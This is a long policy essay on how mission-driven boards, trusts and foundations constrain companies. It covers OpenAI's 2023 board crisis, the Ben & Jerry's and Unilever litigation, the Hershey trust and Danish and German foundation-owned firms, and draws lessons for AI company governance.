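Anthropic's commitment of 5% of its shares to a Public Benefit Fund in October 2026 is the clearest sign that benefit-corporation status has changed a large decision. Anthropic may use the fund for large donations or for payments to people whom AI has harmed, such as workers who lose their jobs. The 846.8 million shares were worth about $70 billion at the offer price, and directors of an ordinary corporation would have struggled to justify setting aside so much for the public. But Anthropic owns the fund outright. It explains in *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) that it chose a limited liability company over a charity to stay flexible about how to give. The shares are therefore probably not subject to charity law, and an attorney general would have no obvious right to object if Anthropic later changed its plans for them.

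## Directors who used their mission powers: OpenAI in 2023 and Ben & Jerry's

Directors who control a company can enforce its mission without suing anyone, for example by dismissing the chief executive or halting a product. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee both depend on this kind of power. Two boards have used mission powers against investors' wishes. OpenAI's board had almost complete legal control in 2023 but gave way within five days. The board of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had much narrower powers and fought its owners for more than four years before its independent directors lost their seats.

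### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had six members: chief executive Sam Altman, chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the directors' only obligation in running the for-profit subsidiary appears to have been to carry out the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI had advised investors to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

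On 17 November the board, without Brockman, told Altman on a video call that it was removing him as chief executive and as a director. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary, had a few minutes' warning. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered its work. It did not cite a dangerous model or accuse him of breaking a safety rule.

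Press reports collected by Fried and Reiter suggest other reasons for Altman's firing. Some directors thought he was commercialising products too fast, and the board learned of ChatGPT's release only afterwards. Altman had also clashed with Toner over a paper in which she criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic.

According to Gioino, former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. Their testimony fits the board's original explanation better than the theory that it was trying to stop a particular model. The dismissal is still relevant to safety, because directors can hardly supervise risky technology if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them. But these witnesses were also defending their own decision.

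By 18 November Microsoft and other investors were pressing for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One director replied that the company's destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission". That view was defensible because the charity's purpose was to benefit humanity. However, under Delaware law a charity's directors are also expected to protect its property, and OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property into the subsidiary.

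The board held out at first. On 19 November it appointed Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and told staff that dismissing Altman was "the only path" to defending the mission. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. The next day, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Sutskever and Mira Murati, the board's first choice as interim chief executive, both signed it.

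On 22 November the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep his seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings.

Nobody had to prove that the dismissal was unlawful. The directors could have refused to resign, but they might then have controlled a company with hardly any staff, and stronger legal powers would not have solved that problem. A fuller public explanation might have helped, because employees had little evidence to weigh against the possible collapse of a company in which many held equity.

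### The powers of the Ben & Jerry's board

When Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to leave the social mission to an independent board. Nine of the board's eleven seats were for "Class I" directors, who chose their own successors. Under section 6.14 of the merger agreement, the board had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. Unilever could remove a Class I director only if a majority of the Class I directors asked for it in writing. These terms appear in the *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), a court brief from the charitable Ben & Jerry's Foundation and the directors.

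The board could also stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways the directors reasonably considered harmful to the brand. But Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled finances and operations. Ronald Soiefer, then Unilever's chief counsel, said the board was permanent: "It isn't like Unilever can run out the clock."

The two sides kept their disputes private for two decades. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2020 the board told managers to plan an end to sales in Israeli settlements. On 19 July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022. Against the board's wishes, the chief executive added a promise to "stay in Israel through a different arrangement".

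The directors say Unilever initially supported their decision, while Fried and Reiter write that the board acted over Unilever's objections. Either way, the announcement was costly for Unilever. At least six US states ordered their pension funds to sell its securities, and it faced lawsuits in Israel and the United States. Its market value also fell by almost $10 billion in a short time. But Unilever published disappointing results in the same period, and according to the headline of the news story Fried and Reiter cite, rising commodity prices caused the fall.

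In June 2022, without the board's consent, Unilever gave the local business to the licensee, Avi Zinger, to settle his lawsuit. He received the Hebrew trademarks and the right to register Arabic ones, so he could keep selling the ice cream in Israel and the territories indefinitely.

The board sued on 5 July and asked for an injunction. The parties had accepted in the merger agreement that a breach would cause irreparable damage and that Ben & Jerry's would be entitled to an injunction. Judge Andrew Carter nevertheless refused the injunction in August, calling the alleged harm "too speculative", according to Food Dive. An AI company could put a similar clause in a contract protecting its safety committee, but a judge might still want evidence of the harm.

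The parties settled that December. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority and to pay $5 million to human rights groups that the chair, Anuradha Mittal, would choose with Unilever's consent. The company later agreed to pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to support Palestinian almond farmers.

### How the independent directors lost their seats

The directors sued Unilever again in November 2024, less than two years after their earlier dispute ended, alleging that it had blocked a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatened to dismantle the board. They later accused it of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump and forcing out Ben & Jerry's chief executive, Dave Stever, for cooperating with them. In their brief, they allege that a senior Unilever executive told Stever, "You need to fix your board."

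Unilever denied the censorship and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Stempel's *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*. In March 2024, an arbitrator had found that Unilever acted reasonably in refusing to fund two groups Mittal had chosen.

Unilever spun off its ice cream business in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Within days, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit directors to nine years, counting years already served. Mittal and two colleagues no longer qualified. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign a new code of conduct. Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry’s Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported that two directors remained, both linked to Magnum and Unilever.

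Magnum called the changes "wholly aligned with the merger agreement", according to VermontBiz's *Ben & Jerry’s Foundation wins court ruling in lawsuit against Unilever/Magnum*. The directors argued that declaring someone ineligible amounts to removing them, which the agreement allowed only at the written request of a majority of Class I directors. In April 2026 they asked for an emergency order, but the judge refused because they had waited almost four months, according to benjerry1, a newsletter sympathetic to them.

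On 21 August 2026 Judge P. Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that the Class I directors and the foundation had no right to sue on the company's behalf. He wrote that the board's powers were "limited and outlined exhaustively" and did not include that right, according to DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry’s claims against Unilever* (2026). Castel acknowledged that this was "in tension" with the authority the agreement gave the board. The directors can still challenge the new eligibility rules and sue on their own behalf over missed payments.

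The founders seem to have expected more protection when they sold the company. Food Online (2000) reported at the time that two board members could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it violated the agreement. The court did not find that this right, whatever it covered, belonged to the Class I directors as a group. ConfectioneryNews' *Inside Magnum and Ben & Jerry's legal battle* (2026) reported Magnum's argument that only the chief executive could sue for Ben & Jerry's. The parent company appoints the chief executive, so under that argument its own appointee would decide whether to sue it.

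An AI company that wants an independent safety board should specify in writing who can sue to protect the board's powers. It should also prevent the parent company from changing the rules on who can serve on the board. Outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could enforce its approval right, because the contract is unpublished.

### The case for letting investors override the mission

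Critics of mission-driven boards usually worry that directors will do too little, because the company needs money from investors and work from employees who own shares. Fried and Reiter argue that directors may also do too much. They use the term "investor-overriding guardians" for people who can put a mission ahead of profit and whom investors cannot replace. The guardians' pay does not reward them for advancing the mission, and nobody can dismiss them for damaging it. They may therefore cause what Fried and Reiter call "double trouble", both harming investors and defeating their own mission.

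Ben & Jerry's is the paper's main example. Its directors tried to end sales in Israeli-controlled territory, but Zinger, the licensee, ended up owning the local business. At OpenAI, the directors risked destroying the company to remove Altman. He stayed and most of the directors left. Researchers with a reputation for caution later left to found competitors.

Fried and Reiter propose a "kill switch" that would let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They model it on Anthropic's original arrangement, although Anthropic has since apparently moved the power to override its Trust to the founders and employees. Fried told Gioino that guardians under such a threat could push the company in a direction, "but they can't go too far". Fried discloses in the paper that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

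It is less certain than the paper suggests that both boards defeated their missions. Zinger did not get the English trademarks, and the Ben & Jerry's directors won promises of at least $25 million for causes they supported. OpenAI's investors had a bad week, but by October 2025 the company was worth about $500 billion. Sutskever and Murati, two of the researchers who left, had both signed the letter demanding Altman's return, so the failed dismissal may not be why they left. Fried and Reiter acknowledge some of this uncertainty, writing that the directors harmed "or at least endangered" investors and that OpenAI "may well" have become less safe.

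The comparison also covers just three companies, and only Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI had guardians whom investors could not remove. Fried and Reiter concede that the sample is small and say such boards might work indefinitely elsewhere. They would probably answer that investors should still take notice when both such boards in the comparison have had a public crisis. That is a fair warning, but it doesn't establish how often such boards fail or whether an override would have prevented either crisis.

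Ben & Jerry's may not be a clear case of directors overriding investors. In a separate lawsuit by Unilever shareholders, Judge Lorna Schofield found that Unilever had kept operational control over whether to carry out the boycott, according to JTA's *Unilever wins pensioner shareholder case over Ben and Jerry’s Israel boycott*. Fried and Reiter themselves argue that the boycott fell outside the company's "historical social mission", which they say focused on areas such as sustainability and philanthropy. The directors dispute that history, noting that Ben & Jerry's campaigned over Cold War spending and the Gulf War before the merger. If Fried and Reiter are right, though, the directors exceeded their authority, and Unilever could have asked a court to stop them even if it had no power to dismiss them. The likely reply is that a lawsuit would have been too slow to prevent the backlash.

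OpenAI's case is an even weaker argument for a kill switch, since employees, backed by Microsoft's money, reversed the board's decision without one. Fried and Reiter accept that the threat of mass resignation defeated the directors, and they expect the same threat to restrain OpenAI's present board. They could reply that a formal override would be more orderly, and that directors who knew about it might not have tried to dismiss Altman. But if employees can already restrain a board, an investor override gives more power to investors, who have plenty, and makes it even harder for directors to act on a safety concern.

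The most serious problem is that investors have the most reason to use the override when caution costs them the most. Suppose directors hold back a model worth tens of billions of dollars because they suspect it could help someone build a biological weapon. Investors would be weighing an obvious loss of revenue against an uncertain danger. Fried and Reiter reply that a large majority of investors would be unlikely to object if humanity were really at risk, and might fear public anger or government intervention if they did. They expect investors to use the override mainly against unreasonable directors.

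This reply depends on investors recognising a real danger in time. At OpenAI, investors began pressing for Altman's return within about a day, before they could have examined the board's concerns in any depth. An override could also weaken safety even if nobody used it, because directors who expect to lose their jobs may approve a risky release. Fried and Reiter acknowledge that a kill switch would "substantially degrade guardians' ability to protect society", and say they do not know whether society would be better off if OpenAI's guardians were fully protected from investors.

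Their argument is therefore more convincing as advice to investors than as advice to the public. Delaying the effect of a vote to dismiss mission directors might reduce the conflict between investors and the public. With a six-month delay, the directors could still hold back a dangerous model during those months, and investors would not have to put up with a destructive board for decades. But a delay would not have saved OpenAI's board in 2023, when the employees were threatening to leave that week.

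## Hershey: a company controlled by a charitable trust under an attorney general's supervision

A charitable trust that supports a boarding school controls The Hershey Company, the American chocolate maker. The company's other investors have long accepted that they cannot remove the trustees. In 2002 the trustees tried to sell the company, and Pennsylvania's attorney general got a court order against them twelve days after asking for one. He was mainly trying to protect local jobs, and critics still argue about whether that was his role.

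### The trust, the school and the company

Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created the trust in 1909 to fund a school for orphans. The Milton Hershey School now houses and teaches children from poor families for free. In 1918 Hershey gave the trust the controlling shares in his chocolate business. The trustee is a separate firm, the Hershey Trust Company, whose directors also manage the school. Hershey left that firm's stock to the trust, so the trust owns its own trustee, and no outside owner can replace the trustee's directors.

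The trust company could cast 79.0% of the votes at the 2026 annual meeting, according to The Hershey Company's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2026). Most of the trust's shares carry ten votes each. If it converted them into ordinary shares, it would own only 28.0% of the company. The OpenAI Foundation similarly combines a minority stake with full control. But only three of Hershey's 11 directors also sit on the trust company's board, a much smaller overlap than between OpenAI's two boards.

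The trust's shares were worth about $10.3 billion at the end of 2025. Tiarsmith (2026), in *In 1918, Milton Hershey Quietly Put About $60 Million In Stock Into A Trust*, puts the trust's total assets at about $23.6 billion.

The attorney general and the Orphans' Court supervise the trust. The Orphans' Court is a division of the county court that handles estates, trusts and nonprofits. Under Pennsylvania law, the attorney general must be a party to any case that affects a charitable trust. The court may look for facts that neither side has offered.

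### The blocked sale of 2002

In 2002 more than half of the trust's assets were Hershey stock, so one company's bad year could hurt the school. Financial advisers usually recommend spreading such a risk. *The Hershey Power Play*, a trade-journal article, reports that in December 2001 a deputy attorney general, who was investigating alleged conflicts of interest and mismanagement at the trust, encouraged its directors to diversify. In March 2002 the directors voted 15–2 to explore a sale of the company.

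The Wall Street Journal broke the news on 25 July. Hershey's share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30, and people in the town of Hershey protested because they feared a buyer would close factories. Attorney General Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked the Orphans' Court on 12 August to make any sale conditional on its approval. On 23 August he also asked for an injunction, because bids were due on 14 September and the trustees could sign a contract within days of receiving them. Judge Warren Morgan held a hearing on 3 September and granted the injunction the next day.

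Morgan's reasons are attached to the appeal ruling, *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (Colins, 2002). Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of the company, had testified that a buyer would probably cut jobs and consider closing duplicate plants. Fisher could not prove that this would happen, but Morgan held that Fisher did not need to.

Morgan also suspected that the trustees had abused their discretion. They had told the same court in 1999 that the trust had more income than the school needed. They did not explain why they had to sell all the shares rather than sell some and keep control. Pennsylvania had also exempted older trusts from the duty to diversify, an exemption that the trustees' investment consultant did not know about.

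The order allowed bidding to continue but barred the trustees from committing to a sale until Morgan had ruled on Fisher's petition. Morgan reasoned that nobody could reverse a completed sale, so Fisher needed only to raise "substantial legal questions" and did not yet have to show that he was right.

This was a much easier test than the one Elon Musk and the Ben & Jerry's board faced when they asked for injunctions. Unlike in Musk's case, nobody doubted that a trust existed or that the attorney general could supervise it. An attorney general who wanted to stop an AI model's release could use Morgan's reasoning, especially if the developer planned to make the model downloadable, because the developer could never get all the copies back. A court in another state might still demand stronger evidence of harm.

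The trustees appealed at once. Wrigley, the chewing gum maker, submitted a bid, and Nestlé and Cadbury Schweppes submitted a joint one. Late on 17 September the trustees voted 10–7 to reject both bids and give up the sale. The next day Pennsylvania's Commonwealth Court upheld the injunction. President Judge James Colins asked only whether Morgan had any reasonable grounds for it, and left open whether an attorney general may block a lawful sale to protect the public.

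Judge Dante Pellegrini dissented, arguing that an attorney general may enforce a charitable trust's terms for its beneficiaries, here the school's children, but may not use the trust to pursue other public goals. Otherwise the attorney general could take part in the decisions of every charity in the state. Pellegrini also thought Fisher should have waited for an actual agreement, because until then nobody could know what harm a sale would do.

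Colins had ordered Morgan to decide the case within 30 days, but the trustees promised not to sell control unless they notified the attorney general and got the court's approval, so Morgan dismissed the petition as moot in October. Fisher got what he wanted, but no court finally decided whether he was entitled to it.

### A statute for the next sale

Pennsylvania's legislature acted within weeks. Its new rules, amended in 2004, are in the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Prudent investor rule* (2021). They apply to a charitable trust that controls a listed company it received from its founder and has most of its beneficiaries at one main location in Pennsylvania. Few trusts other than Hershey's can meet these conditions.

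Trustees must now consider a company's economic importance to the community where the charity's beneficiaries live. They must notify the attorney general at least 60 days before giving up control and have the company give its Pennsylvania employees at least 30 days' notice. If the attorney general sues within 30 days of receiving the notice, the trustees lose their authority to complete the deal while the case is pending. To win, the attorney general must prove that the company's economic future does not depend on the deal and that blocking the deal is necessary to protect the trust's purpose or the interests the trustees must consider.

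California's 2025 memorandum with OpenAI is weaker because it requires only 21 days' notice and, unlike in Pennsylvania, filing a suit does not by itself pause the deal. A legislature could apply Pennsylvania's mechanism to AI models that cross a risk threshold, although developers would object strongly to a 60-day wait.

### Jobs, votes and schoolchildren

The best-known criticism of Fisher's intervention is Klick and Sitkoff's *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008). After adjusting for ordinary market movements, they found that Hershey's share price rose over 25% on news of the sale and fell nearly 12% after its cancellation. From this they estimated that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion. The trust's part of the loss was roughly $850 million, or about $67,000 for every resident of Hershey.

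Klick and Sitkoff concluded that Fisher had protected the town at the expense of the needy children the trust was meant to serve. They argue that attorneys general tend to neglect charities and may act for their own political benefit when they do step in. The reported advice to diversify makes Fisher's change of direction look worse, as does his statement after the injunction. In the remarks quoted in PLANSPONSOR's *State Wins Order to Block Hershey Sale*, he said the state needed to "take a hard look" at how a sale would affect the Hershey community but did not mention the school.

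The $2.7 billion estimate is a fair measure of shareholders' losses but a poor one of Pennsylvania's. A buyer may pay more for a company because it expects to cut jobs, in which case some of the shareholders' gain is the workers' loss. It is also unclear how much the children would have received. The trust already had about $750 million in unspent income, and the Orphans' Court had refused to let the trustees spend some of it on a research institute for needy children. Klick and Sitkoff see that surplus as a problem in itself, since a trust worth $8.8 billion in 2005 was educating only about 1,700 children. More money would have helped only if the trustees had used it to admit more children.

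The political motive is plausible but hard to prove. Fisher's Democratic opponent, Ed Rendell, also expressed concern about the sale, so opposing it did not set Fisher apart. But supporting it might have lost Fisher a great many votes.

Fisher's defenders can cite Morgan's view that the general public is the beneficiary of every charitable trust, and that the attorney general must therefore make sure trustees do not harm the public while serving the people named in the deed. Morgan also thought Milton Hershey wanted the school, the company and the town to depend on one another. Hershey built the town around his factory and set up other trusts for its residents.

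The evidence about Hershey's wishes is mixed. He never mentioned the chocolate company in the trust deed, and in October 1929 he agreed to merge it with Kraft and Colgate, a deal that collapsed after the stock market crash. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Milton Hershey's Trust* accepts that a trustee could reasonably have favoured or opposed the sale in 2002, but says that the attorney general and the courts turned the basic principles of trust law "upside down". The 2002 statute requires trustees to consider the community in future sales, but it does not show that Fisher was right about the law as it stood that August.

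An attorney general who protects local jobs will not necessarily make an AI company safer. In Pennsylvania, stopping Hershey's sale was also a way to protect local jobs. In California, ordering OpenAI to hold back an important model could put jobs at risk, so the same political pressure would favour leaving the company alone.

### The alumni who could not sue

Fisher's office was also dealing with complaints about how the trustees ran the school. Around 1990 the school's alumni association, founded in 1930 at Milton Hershey's direction, came to believe that the trustees were diverting money from orphans. It took its concerns to the attorney general's office and helped pay for the investigation. In 2002 the office, the school and the trust company signed an agreement that banned conflicts of interest among the trust's managers (Pellegrini, 2005, *In Re Milton Hershey School*). A year later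 they replaced it with one that essentially cancelled the reforms.

The association sued to restore the 2002 agreement. The Commonwealth Court voted four to three to allow the case, finding that the association had a special interest in the trust. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in December 2006. In the opinion (*In re: Milton Hershey School*, FindLaw), Justice Michael Eakin wrote that the association "loses nothing and gains nothing" from the outcome. The trust deed gave it no role and excluded graduates from the trust's benefits. Eakin called its concern "real and commendable" but wrote that this did not give it a right to sue. He said it should raise any objections to the attorney general's actions with that office.

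Other attorneys general wanted that result. Officials from states including Massachusetts, New Hampshire and North Dakota filed briefs supporting Pennsylvania's attorney general in *In re Milton Hershey School* (2006), according to the list of lawyers in the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania's decision. California's attorney general has been more willing to accept help, at least from a charity's own directors.

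The ruling is discouraging for former OpenAI employees who want to enforce the company's mission. Like the Hershey alumni, they know the institution well and may have given the attorney general useful evidence, but neither fact would give them standing under the Pennsylvania court's reasoning. They would also have no obvious way to object if California's attorney general agreed to cancel the 2025 memorandum.

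In 2016, after the attorney general's office again investigated the trustees' conduct, the trust company agreed to limit its directors to ten years on the board and to restrict their pay, and several long-serving directors agreed to leave. The Hershey Company's rules on directors' stock awards still refer to term limits for the trust company's directors. A settlement like this can change who runs a charity without anyone proving a breach in court. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could seek similar changes at the OpenAI Foundation.

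### Chocolate recipes and model releases

These interventions concerned the sale of the company, the trust's money and the people in charge of it, and none concerned how Hershey made its chocolate. Customers who dislike the products have had to use other means. In 2026 Brad Reese, a grandson of the inventor of Reese's Peanut Butter Cups, accused Hershey on social media of changing the recipe (Gioino, 2026, *‘You can’t trust the Reese’s logo’*). Hershey says it will bring back the classic recipe in 2027. Other customers sued over the appearance of Reese's Halloween pumpkins, but a judge found they lacked standing (Eastlake, 2026, *Lawsuit claiming Hershey misled consumers dismissed*).

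The Hershey trust's charitable purpose is to run a school, and the chocolate company only funds it. Lower-quality chocolate wouldn't undermine that purpose unless it ruined the company, but a dangerous AI model could directly defeat OpenAI's purpose. An attorney general therefore has a much stronger legal reason to examine OpenAI's products than Pennsylvania's attorney general ever had to examine Hershey's.

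Stopping the release of an AI model would be harder in practice, though. The plan to sell Hershey became public seven weeks before bids were due, and a retired executive could explain to a judge what a buyer would probably do. An attorney general trying to stop a model's release might have no advance notice and no witness who could explain its likely effects.

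## Novo Nordisk and Bosch: foundation-owned companies in Denmark and Germany

Denmark has a specialist authority for foundations that own companies, whereas Pennsylvania's attorney general supervises the Hershey trust alongside all the state's other legal business. The Danish authority must approve any change to a foundation's purpose, and it can remove board members without going to court first. Bosch, Germany's best-known foundation-owned company, has much lighter supervision because the charity that owns most of it is legally a limited company. Apparently, there is no publicly known case in either country of a foundation supervisor enforcing a product-safety aim.

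Novo Nordisk, which makes diabetes and obesity drugs, and Bosch, an engineering group, are the usual examples of companies that have kept a mission-driven owner for generations. Bosch dates from 1886, Novo Nordisk from 1923 and the Novo Nordisk Foundation from 1924. Outside investors cannot buy control of either company. This gives some reason to hope that the OpenAI Foundation will still control OpenAI in fifty years. But there is much better evidence that foundations can keep control of a company than that they can make it follow a mission.

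### How the Novo Nordisk Foundation keeps control

The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls Novo Nordisk through an investment company it owns, Novo Holdings. Novo Holdings' *Annual Results 2025* puts its stake at 28.1% of the shares and 77.3% of the votes. Its share of the votes is larger because it owns all the A shares, which carry ten times as many votes as the B shares traded on the stock exchange. The published figures imply that the A shares make up about 24% of the capital and carry roughly three-quarters of the votes, so Novo Holdings could sell every B share it owns and still choose the company's directors.

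The Novo Nordisk Foundation's articles forbid it to sell the A shares, according to Novo Nordisk's *Ownership and share model*. Novo Holdings' *The Novo Group* describes the Foundation as "obligated to maintain its controlling ownership". By contrast, the OpenAI Foundation's own board can give up the special stock through which the Foundation holds control.

The ban leaves the foundation exposed to falls in Novo Nordisk's share price. Novo Holdings' assets fell by 34% in 2025, to 694 billion kroner ($107 billion), largely because that share price had collapsed, according to Fierce Biotech's *Novo Holdings sees assets shrink by a 3rd* (2026). Hershey's trustees considered selling their company to avoid this kind of risk. The Novo Nordisk Foundation can sell B shares and diversify its other investments, but it has to keep its controlling stake in Novo Nordisk.

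### What the Danish authority can do

Danish law calls the Foundation a commercial foundation. It has assets that its founder gave up irrevocably, a purpose stated in its charter, and no owner. The Danish Business Authority supervises such foundations under an act whose current text is in Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*. Its main powers are these:

- **Changes to the charter.** The foundation's board may propose a change, but the authority decides. A change of purpose also needs the consent of a second body, the Department of Civil Affairs. Both rules apply even if the charter lets the board amend it alone (section 89).
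- **Orders.** The authority can order the board to correct a breach of the act or the charter (section 24), and can impose daily or weekly fines until it complies (section 131).
- **Investigations.** It can appoint outside investigators at the foundation's expense. They may demand information about the whole group, including the companies the foundation controls (section 25).
- **Removal.** It can remove a board member who has acted in a way that makes them unworthy of the post or has proved unsuited to it (sections 44 and 45).
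- **Consent to unusual transactions.** The board needs permission for anything extraordinary that might make it impossible to follow the charter or might end the foundation (section 61).
- **Lawsuits.** Only the board and the authority can decide to sue the foundation's managers for harm they have done to it (section 127).

A foundation that disagrees with the authority's decision can appeal to a tribunal within four weeks or go to court, whereas in California and Delaware an attorney general must persuade a judge before removing a charity's director. The authority should also find it easier to get information, because the foundation's auditor must immediately report significant breaches to it. By comparison, California's attorney general says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material.

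The purpose of a Danish foundation is also better protected, because changing it requires official permission, while OpenAI's commitments to California require only notice of a change to its business's mission. In June 2026 Denmark's business minister introduced a bill, *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026), that would specify that the authority may allow a new purpose only if the old one is impossible or difficult to follow, or no longer appropriate. The bill would also end the Department of Civil Affairs' part in the decision, leaving one official body to protect the purpose instead of two.

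### What the authority does not judge

Under section 38, a foundation's board must serve only the foundation's purpose and interests. The authority explained, in an answer published by the Danish parliament, that the board must promote the purpose as well as possible and may not pursue irrelevant interests, including its members' own. This duty is stricter than the balancing duty of directors at an American public benefit corporation. But "interests" presumably include the foundation's income, so directors can still take the company's profits into account.

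The authority checks whether the board has followed the law and the charter. The act gives it no general power to overrule a lawful business decision just because it would have chosen differently. Its published decisions concern the sort of misconduct that an accountant or lawyer can recognise. In one, the authority investigated whether a foundation had made grants, loans or payments that broke its charter (Erhvervsstyrelsen, 2017). The decision also dealt with removing board members and making them pay damages. Another concerned a foundation chair who had taken on additional work for the foundation (Fundats, 2024).

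If the OpenAI Foundation were a Danish commercial foundation and its board let the company release a model that had failed its own safety tests, the authority could send in investigators, demand the test results and perhaps remove the directors. But it would first have to decide that the release broke a charter whose purpose is to benefit all of humanity. The directors could argue, as they could in Delaware, that the release served that purpose. The authority might try to treat the release as an extraordinary transaction that needed its consent, but that rule seems to fit the sale of a company much better than the release of a model, which is ordinary business for an AI company.

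Public supervision does not fully explain the long life of Danish foundations either. Denmark had no general statute on foundations before 1985, and no general public supervision of whether they obeyed the law, according to Feldthusen's article on the country's foundation law. Founders could ask for royal confirmation of a charter, which brought the foundation under official supervision, but otherwise foundations were governed mainly by their charters. The Novo Nordisk Foundation was about sixty years old in 1985.

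### How the Foundation replaced Novo Nordisk's board

In October 2025 the Foundation showed how quickly a controlling owner can act. Novo Nordisk's board wanted to add a few directors with new skills and otherwise keep its membership stable, but the Foundation wanted a much larger change, and the two could not agree. On 21 October Novo Nordisk (2025) announced that chair Helge Lund and six other directors would leave the 12-member board, and explained that the board had considered the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes". The seven included every shareholder-elected director except Kasim Kutay, whom the company did not count as independent. The four directors elected by employees stayed.

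Stockholders met on 14 November, 24 days after the announcement, and elected the Foundation's candidates. The Foundation did not have to prove misconduct, and neither side described any role for the Danish Business Authority. The authority can remove members of the Foundation's own board, but not members of the board of the company the Foundation owns.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) gave commercial reasons. It said it wanted new skills to support the chief executive, Mike Doustdar, and help the company regain "growth momentum". Its statement did not address the safety of any medicine. The Foundation could use the same votes to dismiss directors who ignored safety, but an owner whose assets have just shrunk by a third might also use them against directors who seem too cautious.

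The episode is also an easier test than the one OpenAI's board failed in 2023. The Foundation supported the chief executive and his plans, so managers and employees had little reason to rebel. The episode does not show whether a foundation could force out a chief executive whom the staff and investors wanted to keep.

The new chair of Novo Nordisk, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also chairs the Foundation. He intended to stay for two or three years and find a successor. Novo Nordisk's account of the meeting (2025) quoted him promising to look after the interests of "all shareholders", not only the Foundation's. That is reassuring for investors, but he now leads both the company's board and the Foundation's supervision of the company. Danish law allows a foundation's chair to lead the board of a company the foundation controls, but not to be an executive of that company unless the authority makes an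 exception.

### Bosch's charity has the money but not the votes

Bosch separates share ownership from voting control. The Robert Bosch Stiftung, a charity, owns about 94% of Robert Bosch GmbH, the parent company of the Bosch group, and is funded by its dividends. When the Bosch family reorganised its holding, the Robert Bosch Stiftung (2020) explained that about two percentage points of the 94% belong to a smaller foundation that it administers. The family kept 0.001% of the capital and about 7% of the votes.

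The Stiftung has no votes because it transferred them to Robert Bosch Industrietreuhand KG, a limited partnership that holds the majority of the voting rights. The family has 7%, so the partnership would have about 93% if nobody else has a vote. Bosch describes the partnership's task as protecting the company's long-term existence, especially its financial independence. Like Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, the Industrietreuhand has power over a company without a large claim on its profits. But Anthropic's trustees are supposed to consider the public, while the Industrietreuhand's stated task is to look after Bosch.

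Bosch deliberately keeps its charity separate from its business. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *The Bosch Constitution* quotes Hans Merkle, who ran Bosch in 1972, as saying that this lets the charity do good in society without casting doubt on how Bosch itself does business. A safety mission needs almost the opposite, since OpenAI's nonprofit is supposed to question how OpenAI does business. OpenAI's abandoned plan of 2024 resembled Bosch's arrangement more than Novo Nordisk's, because the nonprofit would have held shares and funded good works without controlling the business.

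Although "Stiftung" means foundation, the Stiftung is a GmbH, a German limited company, and its auditors examine its accounts under ordinary commercial law. Germany's state foundation authorities supervise foundations in the strict legal sense, not limited companies, so the Stiftung's shareholders can change its articles without an authority's approval. The Industrietreuhand is a partnership, so these authorities don't supervise it either.

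That leaves the tax office as the main public check on whether the Stiftung is acting as a charity. It examines whether the Stiftung's articles and spending meet the conditions for tax exemption. If they do not, it can withdraw the exemption and demand unpaid tax, a serious penalty for an organisation with such a large income. But it cannot replace the people who vote Bosch's shares, and a defective brake or power tool would not normally affect whether the Stiftung spends its dividends on charity.

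The European Law Institute's *European Enterprise Foundations Model Law* compares European countries and concludes that the nature and powers of their foundation authorities "differ substantially". We can therefore infer little about how closely anyone supervises a foundation from the fact that it owns a company.

### What the research shows

Most of the evidence on how foundation-owned companies perform comes from Denmark, and much of it from Steen Thomsen and his co-authors. An early study, *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996), used accounts from the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992. It found that foundation-owned companies performed slightly better than those owned by individuals or by many scattered investors.

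This surprised him, because theory suggests they should do worse. *Performance Drivers in Foundation Owned Firms* (2023) gives two reasons. A foundation's directors do not get rich if the company does well, so they may watch managers less closely. A foundation that refuses to dilute its control may also leave its company short of capital. But an owner that never intends to sell can wait for research or expensive equipment to pay off, which may especially help a drug company.

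A later Danish study, *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018), found that foundation ownership was much more stable than other kinds of ownership. Foundation-owned companies borrowed less, replaced their managers less often and survived longer. They also scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment.

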